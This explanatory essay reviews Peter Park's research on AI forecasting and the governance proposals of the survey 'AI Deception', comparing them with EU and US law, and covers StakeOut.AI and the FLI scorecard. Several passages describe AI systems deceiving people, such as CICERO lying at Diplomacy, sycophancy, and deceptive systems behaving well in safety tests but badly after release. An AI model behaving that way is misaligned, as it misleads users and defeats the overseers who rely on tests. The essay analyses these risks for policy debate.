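In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 language models 31 yes-or-no questions from a later Metaculus tournament, three times each, and used the median answer to each question as the combined forecast. These forecasts scored 0.20, and those of the tournament's crowd of 925 human forecasters scored 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant.

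The machines' score was the same as when GPT-4 lost to the human crowd a few months earlier, but the human crowd's score worsened from 0.07 to 0.19. The questions were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but harder questions or a weaker crowd would explain the new result better than any benefit from combining models. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15 in the second study, better than both crowds. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't show that the group of models beat its individual members.

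The evidence that the two crowds were equally good is also weak. An additional, unplanned test could only rule out differences larger than about 0.08, a range the researchers call wide. By comparison, the human crowd was only 0.06 better than someone who always answered 50%. The researchers also list the small number of questions as a central limitation.

The models also tended to say yes. Their average forecast was 57%, although only 14 of the 31 events happened. (The test statistic reported for this bias, 86.2, is far too high; the published mean and spread imply about 11, which is still overwhelming evidence.)

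In a second experiment, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging the human and machine forecasts worked even better, so the models didn't make the best use of the human forecast.

### An assistant that helps even when it is bad

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether a language model could help people forecast. They asked 991 online participants six numerical questions, such as how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to make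 forecasts.

The score here was the distance between a participant's answer and the true figure, rescaled so the six questions could be combined. Average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the bad one. The assistants reduced error by 24% and 28%, respectively, and the difference between them was not significant.

Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped as much as the good one, even though its own forecasts were worse on all six questions. Its estimate for the migrant question was 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high. The researchers suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model helped people think. A simpler explanation is that most people don't know what the Dow Jones Transportation Average is, and even a poor estimate puts them in the right range.

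A question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network also distorted the comparison, possibly because some participants gave the price of a bitcoin instead. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, and it uses only five questions.

The main weakness is that every participant had some kind of chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model that gives numerical forecasts helps more than a weak one that doesn't, but not that people forecast better with AI than without it. The researchers also warned that the benefit of combining people and machines might not last. They noted that human help made a difference in chess for about ten years before machines became much stronger than people.

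### Forecasting since then

These studies used models from 2023, so they can't show how well current AI systems forecast. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (July 2026) uses a more demanding human benchmark, a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and prices move as bettors react to news and to each other. The groups of language models it tested fell well short of the market.

According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, this doesn't contradict the silicon crowd study, because the earlier human benchmark was a panel of generalists who answered at the same time without interacting. That description is too simple, because Metaculus forecasters could revise their answers, and the crowd's forecast was already visible for about half the questions when the researchers recorded it. But they recorded it soon after each question opened, so the crowd had little time to improve. The newer result is probably better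 evidence of what machines still had to match in 2026. It doesn't rule out better results from models that can search for news or debate their estimates, and the 2026 paper suggests letting models respond to each other.

Schoenegger and Park made the clearest connection between forecasting and existential safety. An AI system pursuing a harmful goal over many years would need to predict the consequences of its actions, so they took GPT-4's poor result as a sign that this danger was low in 2023, and urged researchers to keep measuring it. GPT-4 scored better in the very next tournament, which shows that its result on 23 questions was weak evidence of low danger.

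The two later studies fit FLI's definition less well because they are mostly about making forecasts cheaper and more accurate. Measuring a potentially dangerous ability could help reduce existential risk, but the silicon crowd study mainly presents its method as a practical tool that costs about a dollar per forecast.

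## What did Park propose for governing AI, and what came of it?

At the end of *AI Deception*, a survey of deceptive AI, Park and his co-authors ask governments to regulate AI systems that can deceive, delay releases until safety tests show that a system can be trusted, make AI systems identify themselves as AI, and oversee research that could give machines deceptive abilities. By December 2026, the EU and several US states required chatbots to identify themselves in at least some settings. The other proposals had made much less progress.

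Park also campaigned for AI regulation through StakeOut.AI, a nonprofit separate from the fellowship that closed in February 2024.

### High risk by default

The EU's AI Act, still a draft when the preprint came out, has four levels of risk: minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. It bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk and puts special duties on the developers of high-risk systems. Park and colleagues wanted any system capable of deception to count as high or unacceptable risk by default.

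Park and his co-authors adapted the duties from the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act. Developers would have to test for deception before and after release, tell users about the risks, and give regulators technical documents in advance. They would log a system's outputs automatically, report deceptive incidents, and flag potentially deceptive outputs to users. They would also make human oversight possible, build backup systems that could correct deception, keep the system away from critical infrastructure, and protect it from theft.

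Keeping logs and preventing theft are ordinary good practice. Flagging deceptive outputs is much harder because it requires a reliable detector, and *AI Deception* itself says detection methods are in "preliminary stages". Without a reliable detector, a developer could do little more than attach the same warning to every output.

The proposal also fits awkwardly into the Act because it would have changed the basis of classification. The Act classes most systems by what people use them for, so a program that screens job applicants is high-risk even if it never misleads anyone, while one that wins at Diplomacy by lying is not.

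Article 5 of the final Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. That would cover a sales bot that tricks people out of their savings but not a poker bot that bluffs, which seems more sensible than a rule based only on a system's capacity to deceive.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include LLMs, are closer to what Park and his co-authors wanted. If a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, so the usual trigger is the amount of computation rather than deception.

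An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even if the EU had classed deceptive systems as high-risk, those duties would not yet apply to their developers.

### Would the rule cover nearly every chatbot?

Park and his co-authors count sycophancy and the repetition of common myths as deception, and nearly every LLM does some of both. Read literally, their rule would probably classify even an assistant that summarizes emails as at least high-risk.

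They seem to have intended something this broad, since they explicitly include LLMs and set no minimum for how often or how skilfully a system must deceive. They answer a different objection, that single-purpose systems such as CICERO and AlphaStar should be exempt because they only play games. They reply that abilities developed for games could later spread to other products.

That reply doesn't help with LLMs, because if almost all of them are high-risk, the label can't help a regulator distinguish a model that schemes from one that repeats a myth. Park and his co-authors also don't explain what would move a system from "high" risk, which means paperwork, to "unacceptable" risk, which means a ban. The words "by default" suggest that a developer could argue for a lower level, but Park and his co-authors don't describe how.

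Anthony Cohn, who otherwise supported the proposals, raised another difficulty in the Science Media Centre's roundup. Honesty can conflict with avoiding harm, for instance when the truth would hurt someone's feelings, so he thought deceit could sometimes be desirable. A program that plays a dishonest supplier so that trainees can practise negotiating needs to be able to deceive to some degree.

A narrower rule could apply only when a product could do serious harm and controlled tests show that its model misleads people because it gains something from it. That would exclude most harmless cases, but it would require tests that the model can't recognize as tests.

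### Trust before release

The preprint of *AI Deception* calls for a legal duty to postpone releasing an AI system until reliable safety tests have "proven" it trustworthy. The journal version requires only that the tests have "demonstrated" this, which is more realistic, and adds legal liability for breaking the testing rules. Both versions recommend that developers release systems gradually so that they can find and fix problems early.

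However, the same survey warns that deceptive systems may behave well in tests and badly afterwards, so passing a test does not prove that a system is trustworthy. Gradual release helps somewhat because developers can watch the system in real use, but only if they can recognize deception.

Harin Sellahewa of the University of Buckingham told the Science Media Centre that the survey gave too little detail about the systems' guardrails to show whether the AI had broken through them or they had been too vague to begin with. He wanted developers trained to set precise limits, and called such training an essential safety mechanism missing from the survey. This is a reasonable addition, though precise limits are much easier to write for a board game than for a chatbot.

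No US federal law requires developers to prove that an AI model is safe before releasing it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which has passed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to Park's recommendation because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is broader than liability for breaking testing rules.

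### Bots that identify themselves

Park and his co-authors want customer-service chatbots to introduce themselves as AI, and AI-generated images and videos to carry a visible sign, such as a thick red border. As an example of what can go wrong, they cite a mental-health provider that used GPT-3 to offer counseling without making this clear to users.

Anyone can crop out a border, so *AI Deception* also suggests watermarks, which are statistical patterns hidden in an AI system's output. AI companies could keep databases of their systems' output, and people could digitally sign their own work. The journal version is more cautious about watermarks and cites a finding that they are easy to remove or forge.

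*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports that AI was better than people at creating a feeling of closeness, but only when it was labelled as human. Telling people that they are talking to a machine therefore seems to change how they respond. However, a labelling law won't stop scammers, who have no reason to obey it.

This was also the least controversial proposal. Michael Rovatsos, who disliked much of the survey's language, told the Science Media Centre that the law should require disclosure whether or not an AI system might deceive anyone.

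EU law now comes close to this. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, companies must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read, although generators already on the market apparently had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. These duties cover much more than customer service, but they don't require a visible mark, such as a red border, on ordinary AI images.

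The US has a patchwork of state laws. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. New York and California now require disclosure from companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, and New York requires a reminder every three hours. Maine's law covers chatbots in commerce that a reasonable consumer could mistake for a person.

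### Oversight of research

The proposal to oversee research came out of the CICERO case. Park and his co-authors thought an ethics board might have steered Meta away from Diplomacy and toward a collaborative game. The preprint of *AI Deception* calls it "important" to oversee research on dangerous abilities such as deception. The journal version mostly softens this, saying that "some forms of oversight" may be important.

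The AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach by exempting systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Some freedom is justified because researchers who want to test a lie detector need models that lie. A board that blocked every project involving deception would also block work for which the survey recommends government funding. Requiring researchers only to justify their choice of task would be much less burdensome, and a company could set up such a review without waiting for a law.

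### Did lawmakers use the survey?

No document links the survey to any of these laws, and the dates mostly count against a link. California passed its bot law in 2018. The EU's 2021 draft, which Park and his co-authors cite, already required chatbots to identify themselves, and the European Parliament backed a ban on deceptive techniques in June 2023, two months before the preprint. The survey may have helped make the case for rules that lawmakers were already considering.

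The clearest sign that the survey reached policy work is that a United Nations brief on AI deception lists it as a resource. The brief, available from United Nations University, is by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The Board argues that regulation, monitoring and safer design need to advance together, which is close to Park's position, but it can only give advice.

### StakeOut.AI and the governance scorecard

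Park founded StakeOut.AI with Harry Luk and a third person, whom Into AI Safety's *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (3)* does not name because of the requirements of her current job. The group wanted AI to assist people, not replace them. It tried to build public pressure for regulation by publicizing stories of people AI had already harmed, such as artists who had lost work and victims of sexual deepfakes. Many AI safety groups preferred to persuade officials and experts privately, and some people in the field worried that a mass campaign would backfire.

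Its most visible project was research for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), which came out on 30 October, two days before the UK's international summit on AI safety. The scorecard compares 17 proposals for governing AI on 12 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a proposal requires independent audits, makes developers prove safety, imposes liability, or avoids exempting open-source models.

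The scorecard gives no totals, but a count of its marks shows that Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to "shut it all down" met all 12 criteria. FLI's own policy met 11, the EU's compromise proposal for the AI Act eight, President Biden's executive order six, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy five.

These numbers measure how strict a proposal is, not how good it is. None of the criteria covers cost, feasibility or the chance that governments will agree, so a worldwide shutdown gets full marks. Four criteria give a proposal a mark for not doing something, such as exempting the military or advocating the replacement of humanity, and Anthropic earned four of its five marks this way. FLI also chose the criteria and used them to mark its own policy, so the scorecard is better read as a checklist of what FLI wanted.

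The Future of Life Institute thanks "Dr. Peter Park from MIT" for the research behind the scorecard and doesn't mention the nonprofit StakeOut.AI. Into AI Safety, however, covers the scorecard as part of StakeOut.AI's work, so it is unclear whether Park did the research as a fellow, as director of StakeOut.AI, or both. Either way, he helped with a campaign document for the organization that had awarded his fellowship.

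### Comments, petitions and closure

StakeOut.AI also held a webinar for Hollywood actors about the threat to their jobs and promoted open letters. It submitted comments to at least three US government agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Office of Management and Budget, which was drafting rules for how federal agencies use AI. It also wrote to the Copyright Office, which was studying AI and copyright. That office had received more than 10,000 comments by December 2023, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Study*, so a single submission was unlikely to make much difference.

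Into AI Safety's *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (2)* lists three petitions the group started, which called for AI safety regulation, a ban on deepfakes, and a ban on superintelligence.

StakeOut.AI dissolved in late February 2024 because, according to Into AI Safety, "no granter would fund them". No funder appears to have explained its decision publicly. The group had put its campaigns ahead of fundraising in its early months, and it admitted that it couldn't offer the cost-effectiveness estimate that effective altruist funders often expect. Either of these, or doubts about mass campaigning, could have hurt its chances.

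### Open weights, liability and superintelligence

Some AI companies publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. StakeOut.AI's petition *Ban Superintelligence* attacks Meta for planning to do this with superintelligent systems, because criminals, terrorists and hostile states could download them too. The survey's preprint also raised the concern that research like Meta's could contribute to deceptive open-source models, a phrase missing from the journal version.

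The usual objection is that open weights let outside researchers study models and keep a few companies from controlling the technology. This objection is strong for ordinary models, since some of the best recent tests of deception used open ones and FLI itself warns about power concentrating in a few corporations. It is much weaker for the superintelligent systems in the petition, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. People disagreed more about how dangerous open models already were in 2023, and the reading list for Park's interview with Into AI Safety includes skeptical writing, such as the essay *Exaggerating the risks*.

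The journal version of *AI Deception* proposes making companies legally liable for breaking safety-testing rules. On its own, this would let a company that passed a bad test escape responsibility for harm its product caused. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) policy published with the scorecard goes much further, holding developers liable for harm from all but the safest class of systems, even if the harm came from a stolen copy or a version modified by someone else. A developer could reasonably object that it can't control what strangers do with its model, and that such a rule would end most open releases. FLI credits Park only with research for the scorecard, so the policy may not reflect his own position.

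The superintelligence petition calls for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on superintelligence until governments adopt standards scientifically shown to keep such systems controllable and acting in humanity's best interest. It defines superintelligence as something that "vastly outsmarts the best human brains in every field". But its list of synonyms also includes human-level AI and any "advanced AI" with abilities far beyond the technology of the day, so the ban is much broader than the title suggests.

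The biggest problem with a moratorium is enforcement, because any countries or companies that ignored it would gain the lead. The petition calls for international collaboration but doesn't explain how anyone would check compliance. It is addressed to President Biden and the United Nations and drew about 1,500 signatures.

A similar demand later attracted far more support. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) organized a call to prohibit superintelligence, whose signers included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* has since collected more than 71,000 signatures. It would keep the prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely. That is close to StakeOut.AI's condition, but nothing shows that FLI took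 the idea from Park's petition.
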